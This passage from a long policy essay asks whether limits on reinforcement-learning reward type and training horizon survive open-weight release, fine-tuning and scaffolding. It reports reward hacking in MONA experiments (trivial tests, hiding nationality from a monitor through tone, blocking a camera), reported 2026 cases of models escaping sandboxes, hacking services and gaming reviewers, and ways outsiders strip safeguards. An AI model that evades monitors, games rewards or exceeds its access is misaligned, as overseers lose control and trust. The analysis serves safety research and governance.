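# Tying limits on AI training objectives to the release of model weights and fine-tuning access

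## What are limits on reward type and horizon?

Limits on reward type and horizon are restrictions that an AI developer places on its own reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model makes attempts and a score determines which ones are reinforced. Under a limit on reward type, the developer may reward only steps that an overseer approves, and not final results. Under a limit on horizon, the developer may stop later consequences from counting towards the score of an earlier action. Researchers who favour these limits expect them to make models less inclined to pursue distant goals in ways nobody foresaw. But the limits bind only the developer who adopts them, and anyone who has a copy of the model, or can train it further through a paid service, may be able to add what the developer left out. This raises the question of whether these limits also need rules on who gets the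 model and who may train it.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The resulting model is very good at imitating human writing, and can continue an essay or a computer program as a person might. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions paired with good answers, so that the model learns to answer questions.

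Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores rather than on answers to copy. The model produces an attempt, a person, a program or another model scores it, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers first used the method to make chatbots' replies more helpful, with human raters supplying the scores (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). They then used it to improve models' skill at mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and at longer jobs in which the model uses tools over many steps. Each of these longer jobs needs an environment, consisting of a task, the tools the model may use, and the rule that computes the reward.

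A model's weights store the results of its training. Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Several of these also sell fine-tuning, where a customer uploads examples and the company adjusts a private copy of the model. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer instead supplies tasks and a grader, and so chooses part of the training objective (what the training run rewards) without holding the weights. A person or firm that modifies someone else's model, through open weights or a fine-tuning service, is a downstream developer.

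### Reward type and training horizon

An outcome reward depends only on the final result of a task, however the model reached it. A process reward depends on an overseer's judgment of each step, regardless of what the step later leads to. Suppose an agent, a model that acts with tools over several steps, has to repair a faulty program. It might get an outcome reward if all the tests pass at the end, or a process reward for each edit that a reviewer finds sensible on reading it. An agent that deletes the failing test would get the full outcome reward, but an attentive reviewer would give it no process reward for that edit.

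The training horizon is how far ahead the consequences lie that can affect the reward for an action during training. Reinforcement learning usually expresses it through the discounted return, the quantity that training tries to raise:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward that arrives t steps after the action, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can choose between a quick patch that earns a reward of 1 immediately and careful groundwork that earns 3 two steps later. The patch is worth 1 whatever the discount factor, and the groundwork is worth 3γ². With γ at 0.9, the groundwork is worth 2.43 and training favours it. With γ at 0.5, it is worth 0.75 and training favours the patch. With γ at 0, it is worth nothing, because only the immediate reward counts. As a rule of thumb, the effective horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps, which gives 100 steps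 at 0.99, 10 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.

Task horizon, which is easily confused with training horizon, is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a finished model completes at a stated success rate. The pretraining objective covers only next-token prediction, yet pretrained models write coherent paragraphs. A model with a training horizon of a single step can likewise carry out long tasks if it has learned, from examples or from an overseer's approval, which steps tend to lead to progress. Capping the training horizon therefore doesn't directly cap the length of task the model can do. Some proposals instead focus on agents in use. For example, *Position* (2025) would regulate AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which may be a poor guide to how they were trained.

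### The case against long-term planners

The best-known argument for a legal limit comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), a short article in *Science*. The proposed limit applies to "long-term planning agents". In a 2024 interview with the lead author, Michael Cohen, for the Center for AI Policy's podcast, Jakub Kraus gave the article's definition as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen named reinforcement learning agents with a long horizon as the central example in current research.

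The argument is that training pushes an agent to maximise its reward, which people control and may at some point withhold. An agent that plans far ahead, and does so much better than people can, will get more reward if nobody can withhold it, so it has an incentive to deceive its overseers or remove them from the loop. This incentive does not require malice. A short horizon weakens it considerably, because an agent that gives no weight to next year's reward gains nothing by protecting that reward from interference.

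On this view, testing will not settle whether a particular agent is dangerous. To learn whether an agent would take an opportunity to escape control, testers must offer it one. A real opportunity may lead to catastrophe, but a capable agent may recognise a fake one and behave well until deployment. Cohen expects fake opportunities to fool weaker systems for years and then stop working, so a long record of passed tests would be little evidence about the first agent that recognises them. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Cohen worked, argues that governance has to allow for systems that nobody can safely test. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that the resources needed to build them should be strictly controlled.

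How much of this applies to real models depends on whether reinforcement learning produces a system that seeks reward. Cohen's fuller version of the argument assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, acts rationally under uncertainty, loses little by experimenting with its own inputs, and cannot rule out that tampering with its reward signal would benefit it. He granted in 2024 that chatbots fitted poorly, because they were weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, which weakens that concession, but the argument is still strongest for systems that get their abilities from reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

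Cohen has also described a design for a compliant agent, which he calls boxed myopic AI. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and is trained in episodes. When the person presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves. Nothing the agent causes outside the room can affect its reward for that episode, so training gives it no reason to influence events there. Cohen admits that such an agent could not deal with the economy at high frequency and would be inconvenient for some uses.

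If "resources" covers pretrained models, then Cohen and colleagues have already proposed something very close to a rule on releasing weights, because a strong pretrained model is a large part of what one needs to build a capable agent. Their abstract does not list the resources, and it is unclear whether they meant to include pretrained models. In the interview, Cohen discussed a threshold on the amount of computation used in training and export controls on chips. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people. He also said that someone might retrain an imitator towards another objective and unlock abilities it had never displayed, though he was unsure how easy that would be. Later, while defending SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, he said that models whose release carries a substantial risk of critical harm should not be open. Together, these last two remarks come close to a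 rule on release, though Cohen did not connect them himself.

### One step at a time: MONA

Cohen and colleagues would forbid a class of agent, whereas *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how one might train a capable agent under a limit. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The paper focuses mainly on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff, because an overseer may see nothing wrong with any single step.

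MONA sets the discount factor γ to 0 in training, so each action is optimised only for the reward that arrives with it. An agent with no regard for the future would be useless at most jobs, so an overseer supplies the foresight by adding to each step's reward an estimate of how much that step improves the prospects of the whole task. The agent still learns to plan, but it learns only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer beforehand. Formally, MONA chooses the action that maximises r_I + r_A, the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, whereas ordinary training maximises the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything after it.

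The clearest demonstration uses a two-step coding task. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness but, by design, not for whether they cover the problem. The program's score is the share of tests it passes, and this score counts ten times as much as the score for the tests. In one problem, the program must determine whether a triangle is isosceles. If the ten tests are correct but the right answer to each is "true", a program that returns "true" for any triangle would pass them all.

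As a made-up example, suppose varied tests and trivial tests both earn 0.09 at the first step, an honest program passes 70% of the varied tests, and the lazy program passes all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with everything that follows, so varied tests are worth 0.79 and trivial ones 1.09, and training drifts towards trivial tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.09 either way, so training no longer favours trivial tests. Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern across ten training runs for each method. The ordinary agent scored higher on its own tests but worse on a held-out set of good ones, while the MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

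A second experiment tested concealment in loan decisions. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Both methods learned to avoid the monitor's penalty. But the ordinary agent scored above the best result possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but for an English applicant with identical figures it emphasised how little disposable income was left. When the researchers swapped the nationality and left the rest alone, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while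 the MONA agent's did not change.

The failures in the same paper suggest that a rule would need to limit both reward type and horizon. Process rewards alone did not help. In both experiments, the ordinary agent received the same step-by-step scores as the MONA agent, but it cheated because training also passed the final reward back to the earlier step. A short horizon alone did not help either. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers kept the one-step horizon but computed the approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job and scoring the result. The agent learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy, and the hack returned. A horizon limit is therefore ineffective if the approval can still depend on outcomes.

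Rewards can also depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to construct the overseer's approval, from safest to least safe. In the first, the overseer asks whether the action would help the overseer personally to finish the task. In the second, which the successful experiments used, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be in the agent's hands, without watching what happens. In the third, the overseer consults a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. In the fourth, the overseer plays the task out in a simulator, and in the fifth, the agent does so. In the last, the overseer watches the real outcome and judges the action by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A rule that requires "process rewards" would have to specify which of these methods count.

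The horizon can also vary by degree. In a third environment, a toy grid, an agent must push one of two blocks into a hole in view of a camera. It can also use one of the blocks to block the camera and score twice. With a very short horizon and a poor overseer, the agent failed to do the job. With a longer horizon it did the job properly, and with an even longer one it learned to block the camera. Better approval extended the safe range to shorter horizons. The length of a step matters as much as the number of steps. A step might be one turn of dialogue or one request to a website, and a one-step horizon gives little protection if a single step is large enough to do unacceptable harm.

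Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one under ordinary training. Their example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant, but it would have earned no approval in advance. In theory the loss can be small. MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer is perfect, and it does at least as well as an expert if the expert's judgement serves as the approval, but real overseers are imperfect and not always expert.

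The evidence is also limited in places. The language-model experiments have only two steps each, in settings designed to elicit reward hacking, and in the coding task the researchers prompted the model to program badly so that training had something to improve. Another experiment, with agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because agents under ordinary training explored collusion but never settled on it, leaving no hack for MONA to prevent. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid longer hacks, since it removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for systems of that time and advised more monitoring first. They made an exception for any system trained against a monitor,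 because of the loan experiment's results.

### Do useful systems need outcome rewards?

The opposing view is that developers need outcome rewards to build the product people want. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an online essay from the months after OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model, asks laboratories to stay with language modelling plus light RLHF. It asks them to avoid what it calls open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving hard problems, but it does not object to building larger systems out of many calls to such a model. One reply agreed about the danger but gave the proposal almost no chance, because people want a system that does their work rather than one that tells them what to do. It also pointed out that a capable model becomes an agent as soon as someone gives it tools and a prompt to keep pursuing a goal, which a training limit would not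 prevent.

Another respondent challenged the safety case more directly, arguing that at any given level of ability, a weaker text generator with a trained chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before its answer) is preferable to a stronger generator without one, because more of the work happens in text that people can read. The essay's author answered that one should not take the level of ability as given, and that rewarding final answers teaches a model to write whatever reasoning wins. The loan experiment supports the second point, at least on a small scale.

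The usefulness argument is strongest where a computer can check the result. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so Move 37 was a triumph rather than a hack. Mathematics and much of programming come close. The MONA paper describes its method as most valuable where outcome evaluations are imperfect, so a sensible limit might exempt checkable domains. But a checkable goal does not guarantee acceptable conduct on the way to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work autonomously for very long periods, that had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The same model found an improvement on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It was told to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and published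 them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this model's persistence, which also makes it useful, led it to break out.

### What the laboratories paused in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and, as Fortune (2026) reported, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Both companies then stopped part of their reinforcement learning. The details come mainly from their own accounts: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its follow-up, *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also covers interventions from earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized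 actions* (2026) also covered Anthropic's pause.

| Company | What it stopped or undid | When | What had to change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three days of training on its Mythos Preview model | February | Environments that had taught the model to game its reviewers |
| Anthropic | All changes to its production training environments | About a month from April | Repair and re-certification of each flagged environment |
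| OpenAI | Internal use of its long-running model | Before 20 July | New tests, and a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks after the July incidents | A classifier to catch escape attempts; manual review for some environments |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
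| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |

These measures restrict when and in which environments training happens and who oversees it, but none of them caps the reward type or the training horizon. If anything, OpenAI trained for long horizons. It found that its models forgot instructions during long runs, trained them to remember, and reported better behaviour as a result. The nearest thing to a limit on reward type is Anthropic's rule against letting rewards depend on the model's chain of thought, because doing so could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic had accidentally broken that rule in some runs, and the April overhaul added technical safeguards against a repeat. Anthropic also modified its new training classifier so that the model would gain nothing by evading it, to avoid the problem in the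 loan experiment.

Anthropic's research offers evidence both for and against a cap. The company trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in, or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In tests where every tool call was simulated, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside infrastructure, and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing comparable. These simulated results give some support to Cohen's worry that reinforcement learning can produce a system that seeks reward. They also suggest a less restrictive remedy than a cap, which is to fix the environments. Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production environments during the April freeze. But this remedy depends on finding the faults, and Anthropic reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed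 correct warnings as false alarms and that some flawed environments went undetected, which is the kind of failure MONA is meant to address.

No published document appears to pair a cap on reward type or training horizon with a matching rule on who may hold the weights or fine-tune the model. Cohen and colleagues come closest, but their position on pretrained models is unclear. Farquhar and colleagues address a developer's choice of training method but not later modification by others. The 2026 pauses covered the companies' own training and evaluation and set no conditions on what downstream developers could train a model to do.

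## Does such a limit survive the release of the weights?

A limit on training objectives governs a training run, which ends before the developer publishes the weights. Nothing in the weights prevents a different kind of training afterwards. Suppose a developer trains a model under MONA and publishes the weights. A downstream developer can then download them, set the discount factor to 0.99, drop the overseer and reward the model whenever the whole task succeeds. If that training works, the result is the long-horizon agent that the first developer declined to build, and it starts with the benefit of all the training the first developer paid for.

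Removing such a limit can take a very small change. In MONA's coding experiment, the two agents differed only in whether the final score counted towards the earlier step. Anyone with the weights, the tasks and the scoring program can make it count again by editing a setting.

The limit is therefore an omission, because the developer left some training out. This does not in itself make the training hard to add later, just as selling a car without a tow bar does not make it hard to fit one. Some omissions do act as obstacles, because the missing thing is scarce. The best-studied case is dangerous knowledge.

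### Leaving out knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject that its developer kept out of pretraining. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents on biology that might help somebody make a weapon. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

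The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics that stand in for the dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the existing test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second test, and their general knowledge did not decline.

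O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which a user might do for innocent reasons, quickly undid those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

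When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered ones. One of the later safeguards blocked this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

The main result is also in dispute. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rewrote the weights of the same filtered and unfiltered models in a mathematically equivalent form. The rewriting takes almost no compute and leaves each model's outputs unchanged, but it changes how fast the model learns from further training. Afterward, the filtered model learned the removed material about as fast as the unfiltered one. When the researchers rewrote only the unfiltered model, they could make it the slower of the two. Their runs lasted a few hundred steps rather than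 10,000, and the filtered model still lagged somewhat on questions outside the training set, so the experiment does not show that filtering is worthless. But it weakens the tenfold figure, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had cited two months earlier as a reason to filter.

Rosati and colleagues also prove a more general result by constructing a toy model that contains no information about the removed subject yet recovers it in a single training step. A developer therefore cannot tell from what is missing in a model how long it would take someone to put it back.

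Even if filtering holds up for biology, it is a poor guide to limits on training objectives. Filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues, but other researchers who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to abuse. O'Brien and colleagues' tentative explanation is that scientific facts are precise and appear in only a small share of documents, whereas a propensity, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge. Pursuing a goal over many steps looks much more like a propensity. Human writing is full of people making plans and carrying them out, so a filter could probably not remove these examples without ruining the model. Reinforcement learning on outcomes, which strengthens the propensity, is standard textbook material.

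### Training a model to resist further training

A developer could also try to make a safeguard in the finished weights harder to remove. Tamper-resistant training adjusts a model so that later fine-tuning brings back the unwanted behaviour only slowly, or damages the model in the process. Researchers measure tamper resistance by how much further training it takes to remove the safeguard.

The inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports that the resistance lasts several hundred steps at best when other researchers attack the same methods. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, and tuned each attack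 to each model. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a broken model that agrees to everything is of little use to an attacker. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The models had at most about 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open models, but nothing in the results suggests that larger models are more resistant.

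*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines six defences and finds that they erode as training continues. The attacker alone decides how long to train, and almost anyone who can run 100 steps can run 1,000. A defence that holds for a fixed number of steps therefore only makes the attacker train for longer, and on present evidence the extra training needed is small.

These experiments dealt with harmful requests and hazardous facts. A defence against outcome rewards would face an additional difficulty, because it needs a description of what to resist. A set of documents can describe hazardous biology, but outcome-rewarded training has no subject matter of its own. The run that turns a model into a relentless agent may use the same programming tasks as a run that makes it a better programmer. A model that resisted one would probably resist the other, and its users would then lose much of what they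 wanted open weights for.

### Old weights, new techniques

Even if a developer publishes a model only after testing that outsiders can't do much with it, the test covers only the techniques that exist at the time. A model's as-released capability is what it can do as its developer publishes it. Its reachable capability is the most it can do after the best modification available within a stated budget. The weights do not change after release, but reachable capability rises whenever somebody finds a better or cheaper modification.

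Reasoning models were an early example. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest open models. It had not been trained to reason at length before answering, and outsiders knew of no cheap way to add that ability. In early 2025, the s1 project released about 1,000 examples of long reasoning collected from a Google model and showed that fine-tuning on them could make an ordinary open model reason at length. The same dataset would work for Llama, and a test of Llama in July 2024 would have missed the resulting gain.

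This gain mattered less in practice than the mechanism behind it, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just published R1, an open model that already reasoned in this way and cost less to run. Casper and colleagues cite the s1 work as evidence of a "capability overhang", an ability that default testing does not reveal, and say that researchers understand such overhangs poorly in open models. The s1 work also suggests a way around a training-objective limit. The people who used the s1 data copied the results of Google's training without repeating it. An outsider might likewise give a model long-horizon habits by fine-tuning it on records of a long-horizon agent's work, without reinforcement learning.

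Guidance on open models has since moved towards assessing what a model could do after others modify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers assess a range of possible downstream variants instead of only the model they publish, much as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before releasing them. But no assessment can cover techniques that nobody has invented, and a release is permanent. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its closed models, after finding that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer may adopt a limit because nobody yet knows how to run long-horizon training safely, but once it publishes the weights, it also accepts whatever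 others later learn to do with them, whether or not they can do it safely.

### Making an agent without training

An outsider can also write software around the model without changing its weights. Researchers call such software scaffolding, or a harness. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines scaffolding as any method of structuring calls to an AI system that helps it pursue goals, and notes that users as well as developers can add it.

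The hardest test of this route is a design that its inventors intend not to be an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. They argue that dangerous agency requires a combination of intelligence, affordances (the means to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals. One part would propose theories to explain a set of observations, and another would use those theories to estimate how probable a given answer to a question is. It would carry no memory from one question to the next.

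The same paper describes how a user could turn this system into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The user writes a program that queries the model about what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result and any new observations to the next query, and repeats. If the goal is to win a contract, the program might query which of five emails a skilled negotiator would send, send the most probable one, and include the reply in the next query. The program provides the memory and the means of acting, the query provides the goal, and the model provides the intelligence, all without further training. A plain pretrained language model can be used the same way, because it will continue a text about somebody with a goal as that person would plausibly act.

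Bengio and his colleagues would counter this with a guardrail. A copy of the system estimates the probability that a question or an answer will lead to harm, and the system withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. This could work on a developer's own servers. With open weights, a user can choose not to run the guardrail, and Casper and colleagues describe such external safeguards as trivial to disable. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and his colleagues accept that technical measures alone cannot remove the risk, and they also call for legislation and international treaties. They list the hostile conversion of a non-agentic system into an agent among the reasons why the world might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself.

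A later paper shows how far the safety case depends on who does the training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, with Michael Cohen among them, require training to be "consequence-invariant". No version of the predictor may gain or lose during training because of what happens when people act on its predictions. This is a stricter limit than MONA's, which lets an overseer reward a step for its expected usefulness. Their main theorem then bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

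P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The theorem groups all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training has favoured some over others, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C stays small, because training receives no signal about consequences. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

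Fine-tuning on outcome rewards introduces the signal that the argument about C rules out. There is then no longer a reason to think that C is small, so the theorem does not support any guarantee about the modified model. The theorem does not cover the scaffolding route either. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent, and they leave deliberate misuse and the safety of such agents outside the scope of the paper.

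A predictor with scaffolding differs somewhat from the agent that Cohen warned about, because its goal is in a text that a person wrote and others can read, and no training has taught it to protect a reward. This removes some of the danger of hidden goals, but it does nothing about a user whose stated goal is harmful. The 2025 paper also warns that choosing plans because they are likely to succeed might imitate reward maximisation and bring back some of its risks, even without a reward.

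It is uncertain how capable such agents would be. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) explains how a scientific harness can make the same model more capable without new training. In its case study of harmful chemistry requests, several harnesses also made at least one model more willing to comply. Custom scaffolding may matter less as models improve, which would make conversion easier. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports findings consistent with stronger models working out useful procedures for themselves. But current models have generally had a good deal of reinforcement learning, including some on tool use, and a model trained only under a strict limit might use the same scaffolding less well.

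### Cost, defaults and dispositions

The expense of long-horizon reinforcement learning might keep most people from adding it to a released model. The published costs of tampering are low, but they are for fine-tuning on text. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and Casper and colleagues think that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good data may be the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues drew on a collection of hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. Long-horizon training raises the costs of both computing and data, because the model has to produce many long attempts, each of which may yield a single score, and somebody has to build environments that it cannot easily cheat. Few individuals will pay for that. Third-party projects have mostly done cheaper things, such as fine-tuning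 the safeguards out of thousands of open text models or building agent software around a model that somebody else trained. A well-funded company or a state could pay, however, and open weights spare it the cost of pretraining. The expense is an obstacle for now, but the developer cannot stop it from falling.

A second defence of the limit is that most people run a model as they find it, so the developer's choices still shape most use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) partly supports this, stating that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open models, though it raises concerns about highly motivated malicious actors. A cautious default removes much of the risk that millions of ordinary users will set loose agents with unforeseen goals, but it does little to stop one capable group from building a dangerous long-term planner.

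The comparison with safeguards also makes the limit look more durable than it is. Most users have no reason to want a model that helps with weapons, but many businesses want an agent that finishes long jobs, and an agent under a limit will often finish fewer of them. An ordinary software company may add outcome rewards to improve its product without knowing that it is removing a safety measure. Its modified model can then circulate as a better version of the original. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, so a user who changes nothing may still be running a model without the limit.

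The most interesting defence is that a model never trained towards distant outcomes may have only a weak tendency to pursue them, and a little fine-tuning might not make that tendency strong. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments gives this some support, because the model misbehaved only after training in them. But the experiment also shows that reinforcement learning can supply the tendency. And if O'Brien and colleagues are right that propensities don't require precise knowledge, a propensity to pursue goals should be easier to add than a body of scientific facts.

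The disposition is also probably never wholly absent. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that pretraining on human text leads a model to imitate human drives, which is why they want to change pretraining. A model trained under MONA would still have learned from ordinary human text. Mild answers in conversation would not prove that the disposition is weak, either. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody has established that a model's answers to questions predict what it does inside scaffolding, where it receives different inputs and its outputs become actions. The paper calls its evidence preliminary.

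A direct test would compare a model trained under a limit with an otherwise identical model trained without one. Researchers would give both the same small amount of outcome-rewarded fine-tuning, place them in the same scaffolding, and measure how far each went to reach its goal. None of these works ran that comparison. If the limited model stayed well behind after modest further training, the limit would be a partial obstacle, and a developer could weigh the delay against the risk of release. If it caught up within a few hundred steps, as models with tamper-resistant safeguards usually do, the limit would protect only the copies the developer keeps.

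## At what level of capability should weights be withheld?

If outsiders can cheaply undo a limit on training objectives, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to judge the model outsiders could make from them. Developers usually decide using a release threshold, a level of capability or risk above which they withhold the weights or restrict access to them. Whether the threshold protects the limit depends on whether the developer applies it to the original model or to the version outsiders could make.

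### A rule based on reachable capability

Let C(M) be the as-released capability of a model M, on whatever scale the threshold uses. A modification m, which may be further training, scaffolding or both, turns M into m(M) at a cost of c(m). In these terms, the reachable capability within a budget B is

C*(M, B) = max { C(m(M)) : c(m) ≤ B }

Leaving the model alone costs nothing and counts as a modification, so C* is never below C(M), and it can only stay level or rise as the budget grows. With a threshold T and a safety margin δ, the rule is to release the weights only if

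C*(M, B) ≤ T − δ

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 8 hours and trains a model under a short training horizon, and the finished model has a task horizon of 2 hours. An outside team with a budget of B, say $1 million, can then use outcome-rewarded training to raise the task horizon to 10 hours. The model's reachable capability is 2 hours over the threshold, so it fails the rule even with no safety margin. But if the developer tested only the model as released, it would pass, and the developer would publish the weights in good faith.

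As-released tests are especially misleading for models trained under a limit. Another invented model also has a task horizon of 2 hours, but its developer has already trained it heavily on outcome rewards. The outside team has less capability left to add and might raise the horizon to only 3 hours. The two models get the same result on the as-released test, but only the one trained under the safety limit breaks the rule.

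The rule can also be written as a lower threshold for the model as released. C(M) must stay below (T − δ)/u, where u is the ratio of reachable to as-released capability. With no margin (δ = 0), this threshold is 5.3 hours for the outcome-trained model, which has u = 1.5, and 1.6 hours for the limited model, which has u = 5. A developer who derives this threshold from ordinary models will therefore set it too high for a model trained under a limit.

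The choice of B matters as much as the choice of T. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes four kinds of actor. Ordinary users don't modify the weights and rely on published tricks. Skilled developers fine-tune on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can do full fine-tuning and build agents. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. According to the framework, a professional team can modify the model once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. B should therefore be the budget of the best-funded group likely to share its work, not that of a typical downloader.

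The budget also has to cover more than training. *Position*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes ways to make a model more capable without changing the base model. Some use more computation each time the model answers. With one such technique, a version of the open model Qwen3 with 4 billion weights performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using between 1.5 and 2.5 times as many tokens. A sensible budget would state amounts for both training and this extra computation, because one group pays for a modification once and everyone who downloads the result benefits, whereas each user pays for the extra computation on every task.

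The *Position* paper says the absolute ceiling of a model's capability is increasingly hard to determine, and that developers have begun to ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. That quantity is close to C*(M, B) with a deadline added. Since nobody can list every modification in advance, testers can only report the best result among those they tried, which is a lower bound on C*. However carefully they search, the margin δ has to cover the gap between that bound and C*.

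The margin also has to hold as modifications get cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a given modification halves every year. After three years, a budget of B buys what 8B bought on the day of release. A developer who wants the rule to hold for three years would then have to test with a budget of 8B or set a margin wide enough to have the same effect. The actual rate at which long-horizon training gets cheaper is unknown, and the developer would discover a wrong guess only after the weights were public.

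### What DeepSeek and others have adopted

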